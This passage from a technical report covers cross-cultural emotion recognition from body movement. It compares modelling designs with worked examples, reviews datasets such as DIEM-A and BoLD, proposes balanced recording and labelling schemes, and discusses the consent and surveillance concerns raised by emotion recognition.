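If 90% of the training clips come from A, a model trained on the pooled clips gives shame a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. It therefore always predicts "shame", which is right 70% of the time in A and 30% in B. If 90% of the test clips also come from A, its overall accuracy is 66%, only four points below the best possible score. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy could easily miss the failure in B.

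Balancing the training data doesn't solve the problem, because the probability of shame becomes 0.5 and the model's accuracy averages 50% over the two cultures whichever emotion it predicts. A model given the culture as an input can predict "shame" in A and "gratitude" in B, and is right 70% of the time in both. It can't do better from these two inputs, because the movement is ambiguous even within each culture.

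A model could also guess the person's culture. If the guess is right 70% of the time, its mistakes are unrelated to the emotion, and the model identifies the emotion with 70% accuracy after a correct guess and 30% after a wrong one, its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%.

| Model | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 90% of clips from A | 70% | 30% | 50% |
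| Pooled, balanced, choosing at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Knows the culture | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Guesses the culture, right 70% of the time | 58% | 58% | 58% |

Guessing helps people in B but makes the model worse for people in A. If 90% of users come from A, overall accuracy falls from 66% to 58%, and the guess would have to be right more than 90% of the time to beat the pooled model. Nishida and Ishiguro could identify a performer's country from movement data only about 70% of the time.

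The example is extreme because the most likely emotion changes from one culture to the other. If the movement expressed shame 70% of the time in A and 60% in B, "shame" would be the best answer in both, and knowing the culture would only change how confident the model should be. The lowered heads in Quebec and Gabon were a case like this.

### Pooling and reweighting

The simplest design trains one model on everyone's clips and gives some clips more weight. For each clip, training calculates a loss, which is a penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The model then minimises the weighted total:

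total loss = sum over all clips of (weight × loss)

If a training set has 900 clips from culture A and 100 from culture B, giving each clip from B a weight of 9 gives the two cultures equal influence. Engineers can also weight clips by the movement they show. They divide the movement's share of all movements in the setting where people will use the model by its share of the training clips. If slumped postures make up 10% of movements in that setting but 2% of the training clips, each slumped clip gets a weight of 5.

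This design assumes that movements have the same meaning everywhere, so it suits covariate shift. Under concept shift, the weights only determine whose meaning counts more in training. The design also can't add movements that are missing from the training data. Large weights on a few people are another problem, because if two performers supplied all 100 clips from B, the model would mostly learn those two performers' habits.

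Another way to use a small dataset is to train on a large one first and then continue training on the small one. Halmai and Gosztolya (2026), in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, tested this on speech. They trained a model on about 100 hours of English podcasts and then on 1 to 20 hours of Taiwanese Mandarin. They compared it with a model trained on about 100 hours of Mandarin.

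For activation, the adapted model matched the Mandarin model with two hours of Mandarin speech. With ten hours, its predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with listeners' ratings, compared with 0.61 for the Mandarin model. For valence, the adapted model needed 20 hours to match the Mandarin model, and both then had a correlation of only about 0.36.

Valence was also much harder than activation for the model trained only on Mandarin, so much of the difficulty didn't come from switching languages. The results therefore don't establish that people express activation the same way in both languages and valence in different ways. Halmai and Gosztolya suspect that the speech network underneath both models, which had learned mostly from English, was partly responsible for the difficulty with valence. They tested every model only on Mandarin, so their results don't show whether the adapted model got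 worse at English. That matters to a developer who wants one model for both groups, because the last stage of training can overwrite what the model learned earlier.

### Conditioning on culture

A model can instead take culture as an input and learn P(y|x, c), the probability of label y given movement x and culture c. Engineers can build a separate model for each culture, as Kleinsmith and colleagues did for posture, or share most of the network across cultures and adjust a small part for each, as Singh and colleagues did for faces. In the worked example, this is the design that reaches 70% in both cultures.

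For intended labels, the culture variable c should be the performer's culture, because the model is learning how that person expresses an emotion. For perceived labels, the observer's culture matters as well. An Iranian and an English observer may label the same dancer differently, and a model given only where the dancer grew up can't predict both labels.

Conditioning requires enough examples from each culture. Suppose a dataset has only ten clips of the ambiguous movement from B, and three of them express shame. The estimate for B is 0.30, but with so few clips it could easily be wrong by 15 points or more. One compromise averages it with the pooled estimate:

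estimate = (n × share in the culture + k × pooled share) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of clips from the culture, and k sets how much weight the engineer gives the pooled data. If k is 10 and the pooled share is 0.66, the estimate for B is 0.48, just low enough for the model to switch to "gratitude". With 100 clips from B and the same shares, the estimate falls to 0.33. The model starts from the common meaning and moves towards the local one as it gets more clips from the culture, which fits dialect theory well.

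The design fails badly when the model receives the wrong culture. In the worked example, a model that mixed up A and B would be right only 30% of the time in both, which is worse than tossing a coin. Singh and colleagues don't report how their model performs when given the wrong group, but developers can easily test this by swapping the culture labels. They can also hide the culture for some of the training clips, so the model learns a reasonable answer for people whose background is unknown or mixed. This is safer than making the model guess the culture, and it avoids some of the objections to inferring it.

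There is little evidence yet on conditioning body movement models on country. The MMAC entry by Suzuki and colleagues didn't test this, because it used country only in a side component during training.

### Removing cultural information

Adversarial training takes the opposite approach and tries to hide the culture from the model. Kaloga and Kodrasi (2026), in *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification*, describe the standard version, which has three parts. An encoder turns each recording into a set of numbers called features. A classifier predicts the emotion from the features, and a discriminator uses them to predict which group the recording came from. The discriminator tries to make its own loss as small as possible, while the encoder and classifier minimise

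emotion loss − λ × discriminator's loss

The minus sign rewards the encoder for features that confuse the discriminator, and λ sets the size of this reward. If λ is too small, the features still reveal the group, and if it is too large, the encoder may discard information about emotion. The method doesn't need emotion labels from the second group, so it is useful when labelled data is scarce.

This design assumes that the model can interpret a movement without information about culture. In the worked example, the model needs that information, so successful adversarial training would leave average accuracy at 50%.

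Hiding the group can cause harm even when one rule works for everyone. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single measurement and two labels, 0 and 1. In the first group, the measurement ranges from −1 to 0, and the label is 1 above −0.5. In the second group, it ranges from 1 to 2, and the label is 1 below 1.5. The rule "answer 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is right for everyone in both groups.

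Suppose the encoder adds 1 to the first group's measurements and subtracts 1 from the second group's. Both groups then range from 0 to 1, so the discriminator can't distinguish them. But above 0.5, the correct label is now 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, and below 0.5 the labels are reversed. Every prediction is right for one group and wrong for the other, so the two error rates always add up to 100%. The original data had only a covariate shift, and the encoder turned it into a concept shift. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the more general point that P(y|x) can differ between the groups for the features even if it is the same for the original recordings.

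Adversarial training also causes errors when some emotions are more common in one group. Suppose 70% of A's clips and 30% of B's clips express shame. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, the model must label the same share of clips as shame in both. A model that is perfect in A then labels 70% of B's clips as shame when only 30% express it, so at least 40% of its labels in B are wrong. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proves a general version of this limit. DIEM-A avoids the problem because every performer acted each emotion equally often, but people don't express all emotions equally often in everyday life.

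Kaloga and Kodrasi tested adversarial training on acted emotional speech in English, French, German and Italian. They trained a model on each language and adapted it to each of the others, which gave 12 combinations. Standard adversarial training lowered average recall by 8.2 points across the 12 combinations and helped in only 2 of them. A version in which the discriminator also received the classifier's predictions as input made almost no difference on average (−0.2 points).

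The large losses don't prove that emotional speech means different things in different languages. When Kaloga and Kodrasi added background noise to German recordings and used standard adversarial training to adapt a model to the noise, recall fell by 19.6 points. Noise can't change what an expression means, so the training method must have been unstable.

A third method did better, with an average gain of 5.0 points and improvements in 8 of the 12 combinations. It trains the encoder, without a separate discriminator, to produce features that lead to equally confident and varied predictions in both languages. This seems to avoid some of the instability, but it doesn't solve concept shift, because a model can still predict with high confidence that a grateful person is ashamed.

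Adversarial training makes more sense for differences that clearly have nothing to do with emotion. *Learning Emotion-discriminative Representations for Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) uses it to hide the speaker's identity instead of the language. Hiding the performer's identity might help with movement too, because when Nishida and Ishiguro trained a model to match DIEM-A movements to the scenario texts, its features mostly represented who was performing. They suggest training a model to ignore the performer's country, but didn't try it. That would probably help if the country signal comes from the size of the recording room, but could do harm if it comes from real differences in what movements mean.

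### Predicting what observers will say

The fourth design treats disagreement as information. If seven of ten observers say "shame" and three say "gratitude", the training target is 0.7 and 0.3 instead of a single correct answer. The loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match those shares:

loss = −(0.7 × log of the model's probability for shame + 0.3 × log of its probability for gratitude)

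The students who judged the Taiwanese performers in DIEM-A often disagreed in ways that a model could learn. According to Cheng and colleagues, the students called 16.0% of the disgust clips and 11.3% of the contempt clips angry. A model trained only on the intended labels learns that each of those performances shows only disgust or only contempt, even if it also looks angry.

Combining observers from different cultures into one set of label shares can hide cultural differences. Suppose 90% of observers in culture A label a movement "shame" and 10% label it "gratitude", while the shares are reversed in culture B. If the two groups are the same size, the combined shares are 50% each, just as they would be if observers within each culture were evenly split. A model can tell these cases apart only if it has a separate output for each observer group. It could then predict that a movement will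 probably look like shame to people in A and gratitude to people in B, which may be more useful than a single answer.

This design assumes that there are enough observers and that they are typical of their group. With ten observers, a share of 70% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, which falls to about 7 with 39 observers. Collecting so many answers takes time. The students in Cheng and colleagues' study needed between one and a half and two hours to judge 288 clips. At that speed, ten observers from each of two cultures would need nearly 1,000 hours in total to judge the 7,992 training clips in the MMAC contest.

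Inventing the shares, as Suzuki and colleagues did, takes much less work than collecting them from observers, but the result may be unrealistic. They divided the emotions into seven "basic" and five "social" ones, and moved a little probability from each label to the others in its group. For a low-intensity shame clip, the target was 88.8% shame and 2.8% for each of the other four social emotions. Sadness got no probability because it was in the basic group. Yet sadness was the emotion their final system most often confused with guilt, another social emotion. The softened labels hardly changed the score, but this is little evidence of how well real observers' answers would work.

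Even with good data, this design predicts only how a person will look to others.

### Combining body, face and voice

Multimodal models have an additional problem, because cultures may differ in which channel is most informative. Many systems have a separate model for each channel and combine the predictions with fixed weights, a step called fusion:

final probability = body weight × body probability + face weight × face probability + voice weight × voice probability

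Suppose a team trains such a system in a country where people show anger openly on their faces. The system gives the face a weight of 0.6 and the body and voice 0.2 each. The team then uses it in a country where people often smile when they are angry but still move and speak tensely. For one such person, the face model gives anger a probability of 0.1, the body model 0.8 and the voice model 0.7. The combined probability is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.36, so the system may well miss the anger. With weights of 0.2 for the face and 0.4 each for the body and voice, the probability would be 0.62.

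In this example, the body and voice models work well in the new country, and all of the error comes from the weights used to combine them. Observers from different cultures may also combine channels differently, as Japanese and Dutch participants did with mismatched faces and voices, so weights that reproduce one group's labels may not reproduce the other's.

Equal weights, like those Nishida and Ishiguro used to combine their eleven movement models, can't overfit to one culture, but they give an uninformative channel as much influence as an informative one. A better solution is to relearn the weights from labelled clips from the new culture. A small set of clips is enough because there are only three weights to learn. Relearning also helps to locate the problem. If it restores most of the lost accuracy, the channel models were fine, and if it doesn't, at least one of them is probably inaccurate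 for the new culture.

### A fair test across cultures

To check whether any of these designs works, researchers can use the same balanced test as for dialects, training one model on each culture and testing each model on both. Kaloga and Kodrasi's results for speech show how misleading it can be to test transfer in only one direction. The table gives average recall before any adaptation. The first two rows compare German and Italian, and the last two compare two English datasets, CREMA-D and IEMOCAP.

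| Test data | Model trained on the same dataset | Model trained on the other dataset | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 92.5% | 72.1% | 20.4 points |
| Italian | 67.3% | 49.3% | 18.0 points |
| English, CREMA-D | 86.4% | 57.6% | 28.8 points |
| English, IEMOCAP | 66.4% | 50.1% | 16.3 points |

Both models lost about the same amount of accuracy when tested on the other language, compared with a model trained on that language. On the German recordings, the model trained on Italian scored 72.1% and the model trained on German scored 92.5%. On the Italian recordings, the model trained on German scored 49.3% and the model trained on Italian scored 67.3%. The average loss was 19.2 points. Because the German recordings were easier, a researcher who compared only the Italian model's scores on the two languages could miss this loss, and one who compared only the German model's scores could overestimate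 it.

The average loss between the two English datasets was 22.6 points, although the language didn't change. The comparison is rough, because the English tests had four emotions and the others had six, but it shows that differences between datasets can matter as much as differences between languages. A test of culture therefore needs two datasets from the same culture, recorded in different places, as a control. Only a loss clearly larger than the control's would be good evidence of a cultural difference. Developers should also choose all the model's settings without looking at labels from the test culture.

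Researchers should collect labels for the test clips from observers in both cultures, A and B. Suppose a model trained on labels from A does badly on performers from B. If its predictions match the labels from A's observers but not B's, it has correctly learned how people in A interpret those movements, and the problem is a concept shift between observers. If its predictions match neither group's labels, it probably can't handle the movements at all and needs to be trained on more examples of them. The emotions the performers intended to express would show which group of observers understood the performers better.

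The results should include a separate score for each culture, with the lowest shown prominently. In the worked example, if 90% of users are from A, the pooled model is 66% accurate overall but only 30% accurate for the worst-served group. The model that guesses the culture is 58% accurate on both measures. Developers may reasonably disagree about which model is better, but they need to see both measures to choose.

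The worst group's score needs a margin of error, because a small group can score badly by chance. According to the *Challenge Description*, the MMAC contest ranked teams by overall macro-F1 and accuracy on 18 performers, nine from each country. If scores for individual performers have a standard deviation of about 11 points, as Nishida and Ishiguro's results suggest, the gap between two groups of nine has a standard error of about 5 points. Such a test would reliably detect only a true gap of around 15 points or more.

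## How to record emotional movement in more cultures

A balanced test needs recordings from every culture it compares, and for most cultures nobody has made them. DIEM-A is a useful model for new recordings because Cheng and colleagues describe their procedure in enough detail for teams elsewhere to copy it. They explain that they began with Japan partly because they already had the money, space and staff for a motion capture laboratory there.

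### How the researchers made DIEM-A

The team hired 54 performers in Japan and 43 in Taiwan and paid them professional rates. The performers included actors, magicians, puppeteers, comedians, clowns and musicians, according to Tohoku University's *A New Database Highlights Cultural Nuances in Emotion-Infused Body Movements*. Their experience ranged from 18 months to 50 years, and they worked in their own language, Japanese or Mandarin.

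The performers wrote three scenarios for each emotion and three neutral ones before the session. The researchers encouraged them to send these in at least a day ahead so that they had time to rehearse. One performer's scenarios for joy were eating delicious food, seeing an old friend after a long time, and physical intimacy with a partner.

On the day, the performer put on the suit with 57 markers and moved every joint through its full range. From this the software worked out the length of each bone, which it then kept constant. That helped it to locate joints even when the body hid some of the markers, for example when somebody lay on their back. After a practice take, the performer acted each scenario at low, medium and high intensity, without a director and without other performers watching. Each take began and ended with the arms stretched out to the sides, which showed the researchers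 where to cut. The neutral scenarios had only one intensity, so the total was:

takes per performer = 12 emotions × 3 scenarios × 3 intensities + 3 neutral takes = 111

all recordings = 97 performers × 111 takes = 10,767

Each performer then watched all 111 takes with the researchers and explained them in a 30- to 60-minute interview. Performers could redo any take they were dissatisfied with, but only eight did.

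One of three bilingual experts translated each scenario into English, and the other two checked the translation against the original in two rounds. The three discussed disagreements until they agreed, and consulted the interviews when the original was ambiguous.

Researchers can now download 10,212 recordings, according to Tohoku University's *DIEM-A*. This version leaves out the first five Japanese performers, whose recordings need more processing.

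### What DIEM-A's choices gain and lose

Letting performers write their own scenarios brings in situations that a foreign researcher might not think of. In Cheng and colleagues' test, one Taiwanese performer expressed contempt twice, once by imagining somebody walking down the street without a mask and once by imagining somebody lip-syncing. Observers chose "contempt" 75.6% of the time for the lip-syncing and never for the missing mask. Researchers building a new database could ask each performer for two personal scenarios and give everyone the same third one, to separate differences in expression from differences in the situations chosen.

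At the other extreme, researchers can write everything for the performers or have software do it. *SocialHumanoid* (2026) describes recordings for which the language model GPT-5.5 wrote all the lines from one template and a fixed list of emotions. This makes the content more comparable across emotions. But the lines then reflect how the model writes speech for an angry person, for example, and only two actors performed them.

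The interviews are valuable because they can capture details that written scenarios leave out. In the earlier Japanese study, most performers had planned details that were missing from their written lists, such as their social role and surroundings. One of the Taiwanese anger scenarios reads only "Being misunderstood", so it is unclear whether the person who misunderstood was a boss or a younger brother. Researchers could ask every performer who else is present in the scene, what rank that person has and whether anyone is watching, then store the answers with the movement data. A model could use these answers to tell a grateful bow from an ashamed one.

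Cheng and colleagues chose professionals because students in their pilot tests gave stereotyped, oversimplified performances. But professionals also have habits from their training, such as a clown's habit of making feelings visible from the back row. If stage training differs between two countries, a model may learn that difference instead of a cultural one. Recording a few untrained people at each site would help to check this, even if their performances were less clear.

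The intensity levels are also hard to compare, because each performer decided what "low" meant. If Taiwanese performers' low intensity looked like Japanese performers' medium intensity, no one could tell from the files. Observers from both countries could rate the intensity of each clip on the same scale.

Cheng and colleagues hope that their planned free labelling will avoid the limits of the fixed list of emotions and better capture what the performers felt. That may be optimistic, because performers who watch themselves long afterwards will partly judge the footage as any observer would. It would be better to ask performers to describe what they felt in a few words straight after each take. At 20 seconds per answer, this would add 37 minutes to a session of 111 takes, or 13 minutes if the performers acted each scenario at only one intensity.

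### Other sources of movement

Few places have motion capture equipment. The table gives a rough comparison with cheaper or more natural methods.

| Method | Realism | Cost per person | Control over what people do | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studio motion capture | Low, because people pose | High | High | People near a laboratory |
| Films and television | Acted, but in full scenes | Low | None | Characters in available films |
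| Online conversations | Fairly high | Low | Some | People with a webcam and good internet |
| Webcam reactions to videos | Medium | Low | Some | The same, and mostly their faces |
| Public footage of real events | High | Low | None | People whom somebody already films |
| Sensors worn at home | High | Medium | Little | Anyone who can get the sensors |
| Dance | Stylised | Medium | High | Trained dancers |

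Films offer the most material for the least money. In *ARBEE*, Luo, Ye and colleagues (2018) describe the Body Language Dataset (BoLD), which they made from 150 films on YouTube. Software cut 220 hours of film into short clips and tracked each character's joints. About five online workers then labelled each character's emotions from a list of 26. The dataset had 13,239 labelled characters when the paper appeared, far more people than any motion capture database has. However, most of them are white men, and film actors pose their emotions too.

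The workers could also see faces and hear the soundtrack, so a label of "anger" may come from shouting, which is not part of a movement model's input. Even with these extra cues, agreement averaged only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was highest for happiness, at 0.39.

When researchers collect labels across cultures, quality checks could remove more people from one group than from another and make the remaining labels look more universal than they are. People could label clips for BoLD only if they scored above average on an empathy test, partly because Luo and colleagues wanted fewer "exotic" participants, meaning honest people whose answers differ from everyone else's. Workers also had to pass test clips. For example, they failed an obviously sad clip if they rated the character's feelings above 6 on a scale from 1 (negative) to 10 (positive). But Asian workers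 rated the test clips more positively on average than White or African American workers did. On one clip they averaged 5.6, compared with 4.4 and 4.1.

The categories are also coarse. About four-fifths of the 5,650 workers were in the United States or India, and the number in India was nearly as large as the number who called themselves Asian. The "Asian" ratings therefore probably come mostly from Indians and provide little information about Japan or China.

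Software that estimates joints from ordinary video makes films, phones and webcams usable for movement research. But Luo and colleagues found that the estimated joints jittered, and that joints were missing when they were behind furniture or outside the picture. The software also gave positions relative to the body rather than the room, so its output could fail to show that somebody was pacing. Such software has improved since 2018, but no program can measure legs that are outside the picture. If people in one country mostly film themselves sitting and people in another mostly film themselves standing, a model could treat that difference as cultural.

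Footage of real events can be labelled by outcome, which needs no translation between languages. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *iMiGUE*, collected 359 press conferences given by 72 tennis players from 28 countries and regions, and labelled them by whether the player had just won or lost. They masked the faces and removed the voices. The gestures are spontaneous, but the label records the result of the match rather than the player's feelings, and a young player may be delighted with a narrow loss to a champion. With fewer than three players per country on average, the data can't support comparisons between countries. Because 258 of the videos follow wins, a model that always predicts a win is right 72% of the time.

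Companies can record conversations on a much larger scale. *The 2026 ACII Dyadic Conversations (DaiKon) Workshop & Challenge* (Tzirakis, Baird and colleagues, 2026) describes 945 online conversations between pairs of strangers, totalling 743 hours. The emotion AI company Hume AI paired people from similar regions and gave them prompts such as "Where did you go on your last vacation?" The pairs could talk for as long as they liked, and averaged 47 minutes. Half of the conversations are in English, and the other main languages are Spanish, Polish, Dutch and German.

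People in these recordings respond to each other, which DIEM-A's solo performers could not do. But the standard video features cover only the face, and a speech model, rather than a person, scored the emotions from the sound. A language model then rated how well each pair got on, using transcripts and the speech model's scores. Tzirakis and colleagues found that audio predicted the emotion scores much better than video did (0.40 against 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They suggest that the voice carries most of the information, but audio had a large advantage because the scores themselves came from the voice. To study movement, researchers would need to extract upper-body movement from the video and ask people from each country to label it.

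Webcam studies can also ask people what they feel, as Cowen and colleagues did when they recorded reactions to short videos. They added an instruction to use the face expressively after some people in pilot tests said they had suppressed their reactions. The instruction produces clearer data but weakens the display rules that a cross-cultural study might want to measure. A better plan would be to give the instruction to half the participants in each country and compare the two halves.

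A large number of clips can come from a small number of people. In the first stage of Brooks and colleagues' study of copied facial expressions, 149 Ethiopians made about 200 photographs each, while 2,576 Americans made about 66 each. Only 26 of the Ethiopians were women. The researchers worked with a survey company in Addis Ababa, and it may be hard to recruit online there without a local partner.

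Researchers who use videos to evoke emotions should choose them locally. Some films standard in Western studies don't produce the intended emotions in Asian viewers, according to *A New Standardized Emotional Film Database for Asian Culture*. If a film meant to be funny embarrasses viewers in another country, researchers who label recordings by the film's intended emotion will mislabel embarrassment as amusement.

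Wearable sensors can record how people move in daily life. *BODYinTRANSIT-Lab* (2026) describes a project, EmoPain@Home, in which people wore motion sensors during everyday activities at home and repeatedly reported their pain, worry and confidence in moving. A similar study of emotion could record anger at home instead of in a studio, with participants reporting what they felt. Because the researchers wouldn't control what happened, they might need weeks to record a few examples of an emotion such as pride.

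Studio recordings can also be more realistic. *InterAct* (2025) recorded two actors at once with 28 motion capture cameras, along with their faces and voices. This method captures how one person moves in response to another, and an actor who bows would have someone to bow to. But it is hard to repeat in many countries, because every scene needs two actors and DIEM-A's sites had only twelve cameras each.

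Dance gives researchers unusual control, because a dancer can repeat the same steps with different emotions. Christensen and colleagues needed only one video camera and a green screen to film their Iranian dancer, and they let the dancer decide how to express each emotion. Clips from stage performances are less useful. *The McNorm library* warns that costumes and scenery can influence viewers, and that experienced dancers may recognise the choreography.

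The main weakness of dance collections is their small number of performers. *A 5-emotions stimuli set for emotion perception research with full-body dance movements* describes two Western collections, one with four dancers and the other with only one. A single dancer's habits can't represent a whole country. Many traditions also favour certain moods. Argentine tango mainly expresses melancholy and Brazilian *samba de roda* joy, so a model trained on both might wrongly label Argentines as sad.

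None of these methods replaces the others, so a sensible programme would use studio recordings for controlled comparisons between cultures and then test the resulting models on movement recorded in conversations or at home.

### Every culture performs and every culture labels

Most existing studies cover only some of the possible pairings of performers' and observers' cultures. Sneddon, McKeown and colleagues (2011), in *Cross-Cultural Patterns in Dynamic Ratings of Positive and Negative Natural Emotional Behaviour*, asked people in Northern Ireland, Serbia, Guatemala and Peru to rate videos of conversations, but everyone in the videos was from the United Kingdom, so a study like this can't measure an in-group advantage. In the second stage of Brooks and colleagues' study, all six countries supplied both photographs and raters, but people rated only photographs from their own country. Any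 difference between Ethiopian and American ratings in that stage could therefore come from the faces or the raters.

A crossed design extends the balanced design to more than two cultures, with observers from every culture labeling clips from every culture. If researchers record people in Brazil, India, Japan and Nigeria and show every clip to observers from all four countries, there are 16 combinations of performer and observer countries, and each clip gets a separate set of labels from each country.

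The cost is easy to estimate. If each country supplies 30 performers, who act three scenarios for each of 12 emotions at one intensity:

clips = 4 × 30 × 12 × 3 = 4,320

judgments = 4,320 clips × 4 groups of observers × 10 observers = 172,800

sessions = 172,800 / 288 = 600

The last line assumes sessions of 288 clips, as in Cheng and colleagues' test. At one and a half to two hours each, the sessions would take 900 to 1,200 hours in total and cost $13,500 to $18,000 at $15 an hour. They would probably take longer if participants chose from 12 emotions instead of eight, or wrote answers freely.

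It would be best to recruit 150 observers in each country for one session each, rather than ten for 15 sessions each, because labels from only ten people would mostly reflect those people's habits. Ten judgments per clip are enough to compare averages between countries, but they give only a rough idea of how people in one country see any single clip.

Researchers can halve the labelling if they give up some comparisons. Observers from all four countries could judge one scenario per emotion, ideally the one all performers share, which would take 200 sessions. They could judge the other two scenarios only for performers from their own country, which would take another 100. The shared clips would still allow a balanced comparison, and the others would provide local training data. But the researchers would not learn how observers from other countries interpret the performers' personal scenarios,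 where cultural knowledge may matter most.

Part of the saving is worth using for a second recording site in one of the countries, as a same-culture control. Recording another 30 performers there would add 1,080 clips and, if people in all four countries judged them, 150 sessions.

The recording would probably cost more than the labelling because it needs 120 professional performers and a motion capture room in each country. However, each performer would make only 39 takes, including three neutral ones, instead of the 111 in DIEM-A. One set of portable equipment could be moved between the countries, which would also remove one source of differences between the recordings.

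### Matching the recording sites

Because DIEM-A's two sites differed in room size and performers' ages, nobody can tell how much of the country signal that Nishida and Ishiguro found is cultural. New projects can easily avoid much of this problem. The simplest way to match the rooms is to tape out the same floor area at every site, using the smallest room's dimensions. Performers could then no longer run in the larger rooms, but the limit would be the same in every country.

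Researchers can set quotas for age and sex before recruiting. With 30 performers per site, they could recruit ten from each of three age bands and equal numbers of men and women. They should also match performers' training across sites, so that they don't compare Brazilian dancers with Japanese comedians.

Every site should use the same markers, software version and file format. The format matters because motion files usually describe a joint's orientation as three successive rotations, and the same three numbers give a different pose if a program applies them in another order. In June 2026, Tohoku University re-exported DIEM-A's files with new rotation orders for individual joints because the old order could cause errors in some poses. If a team combined old Japanese files with new Taiwanese ones, and its program ignored the order stated in each file, the data would contain a difference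 between the countries that was not in the performers' movements.

To check the equipment, one staff member could visit every site and repeat a few simple movements, such as walking three steps and lifting a box. Any consistent difference between the recordings would probably come from the room or the cameras, because the person is the same.

Instructions should match across cultures in substance as well as wording. All performers should have the same time to rehearse and the same freedom to redo takes. Who is in the room also matters, since Friesen's Japanese and American participants reacted less alike when an experimenter was present. If a senior professor runs the sessions in one country and a student runs them in another, performers may hold back in only one country. Local staff of similar age and rank should run the sessions in every country.

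### Emotion words and local categories

A definition can change what performers express even when the translation is good. DIEM-A's English definition of contempt is "Disapproval of the socially or morally reprehensible conduct of another person." This fits both anger at a wrongdoer and the feeling of looking down on someone. Taiwanese performers' scenarios for contempt included seeing someone lie and littering cigarette butts, which fit the definition well. A dataset with a different definition might put some of the same scenes under anger, so engineers should compare the definitions before combining the two datasets' "contempt" labels.

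Researchers usually check a translation by having a second translator put it back into the original language. This catches plain mistakes, but it can miss words that are each other's closest translation yet apply to different situations. To find such cases, researchers can ask speakers of each language to use the words on the same material. Cowen and colleagues compared English and Japanese ratings of the same videos and found that many specific terms, such as "interest", matched better than general ratings of how pleasant or exciting the experience was. A poor match would be harder to interpret, because the two groups may really have felt different things.

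Researchers could also use scenarios to check whether emotion labels mean the same thing in different cultures. The *Challenge Description* says the MMAC contest supplied 2,664 scenarios in English and in the original Japanese or Chinese. Researchers could translate the Japanese shame scenarios directly into Chinese, leave out the emotion word, and ask people in Taiwan which of the 12 emotions fits. If many choose guilt, the two countries' shame labels cover different situations. This would take little work because nobody has to record or watch any movement.

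Letting people answer in their own words avoids a fixed list but, as with the Hadza, makes the results depend on their vocabulary. *Culture shapes how we describe facial expressions* compares Polish with Maniq, a language of Thailand that has a richer vocabulary for the physical details of facial expressions than for mental states. Researchers should therefore record descriptions of movements, situations and feelings separately, and keep answers that lack an emotion word.

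Local researchers should help to choose the categories before anyone translates them. When Luo and colleagues piloted a list of only six basic emotions, participants said that often none of them fitted. In the four-country design, the teams could agree on eight shared emotions, and each could add four that matter locally. The total would stay at 4,320 clips, including 2,880 of shared emotions. Observers elsewhere could describe the clips of local emotions in their own words, which would show whether they can recognise an emotion that has no translation.

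Local researchers also know what people can safely do on camera. Christensen and colleagues found no safe way to study dance inside Iran with both men and women, so their Iranian observers lived abroad. The researchers asked these observers about their childhood experience of Iranian arts and about festivals such as Norouz, the Iranian new year, to find out how much Iranian culture they had absorbed. The second experiment added a quiz on which objects belong to which festival. Asking performers and observers in every country similar questions would let researchers test whether upbringing is a better predictor than nationality of how people move and label movement.

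## Consent, profiling and the uses of emotion recognition

Recordings from more countries could make affect models more accurate, but some objections to emotion recognition have little to do with accuracy. Suppose a police camera labels a man "angry" while he is telling a friend about a bad train journey. The model may make more mistakes with people from his group, or it may be applying one group's idea of anger to people who don't share it. Or he may really be angry and think his feelings are none of the police's business.

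### Unequal errors, imposed meanings and intrusion

*Biometrics*, the European Commission's list of high-risk uses of AI, gives the example of police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture" to predict whether someone will fight. Suppose officers meet 1,000 peaceful people from each of two groups, and the model wrongly flags 50 from one group and 150 from the other, whose members use larger gestures. The obvious remedy for such unequal errors is better data. Training the model on more people from the second group might cut that group's false alarms to 50.

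The errors would then be equal but still common. If officers also meet ten people from each group who do start a fight, and the model flags eight of the ten in each group, 50 of the 58 people it flags per group (86%) are peaceful.

Even with more recordings of a cultural group, outsiders may still label the movements and impose their own meanings on them. Having members of the group label the recordings would help, but they will disagree, and somebody has to decide whose labels to use. Developers could also word the model's output more narrowly. "Most people in Boston would call this posture sad" is easier to defend than "this person is sad", whatever the training data.

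Better data can make emotion recognition more intrusive, because a more accurate model can reveal to an employer what a worker chose to hide. Correcting for display rules has the same effect. If a model were trained to treat the Chinese athletes' restrained displays after beating compatriots as strong evidence of pride, its output would expose a feeling they may have been politely keeping to themselves.

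The American privacy group EPIC told the Dutch data protection authority that emotion recognition doesn't address bias across cultures, that inferring emotions from outward signs is probably impossible, and that the technology helps powerful people control students and employees. The last argument doesn't depend on the technology working. A cashier who knows a camera is scoring her mood may act cheerful all day, even if the scores are meaningless.

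### Does inclusion help people or expose them?

If a model works badly for a community, collecting more data from it makes the community easier to monitor. The recordings are also a risk, since police or insurers may later want them. A community that refuses to be recorded may therefore be protecting itself.

An emotion model still labels people whose gestures were missing from its training data, and the police may act on a label even if it is wrong. Staying out of the data protects people only if buyers refuse to use a model that works badly on those people, and buyers who see only an overall score may never learn that it does.

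People also lose out if useful tools don't work for them. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* mention emotion recognition that assists people with autism or makes workplaces and schools more accessible to blind or deaf people. In a care home, a monitoring system trained on expressive people might overlook distress in a resident who shows it mildly. In therapy, a program that mistook a patient's respectful bow for shame could mislead the therapist.

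For now, these benefits are mostly hypothetical for models that use only body movement. Nishida and Ishiguro say that their contest-winning system scored far below any plausible threshold for practical use. It would be hard to justify recording a vulnerable community today on the promise of better care.

The argument for inclusion is strongest when a community can allow the helpful uses and refuse the others. That is difficult because a model that detects distress for a nurse could also detect it for an interrogator. Some tools can avoid the problem by describing movement and leaving the user to interpret the emotion. For example, a blind person's phone could read out a description of a colleague lowering her head and joining her hands. This would be less useful to an autistic person who can see the bow but wants to know what it means.

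### Why a skeleton is not anonymous

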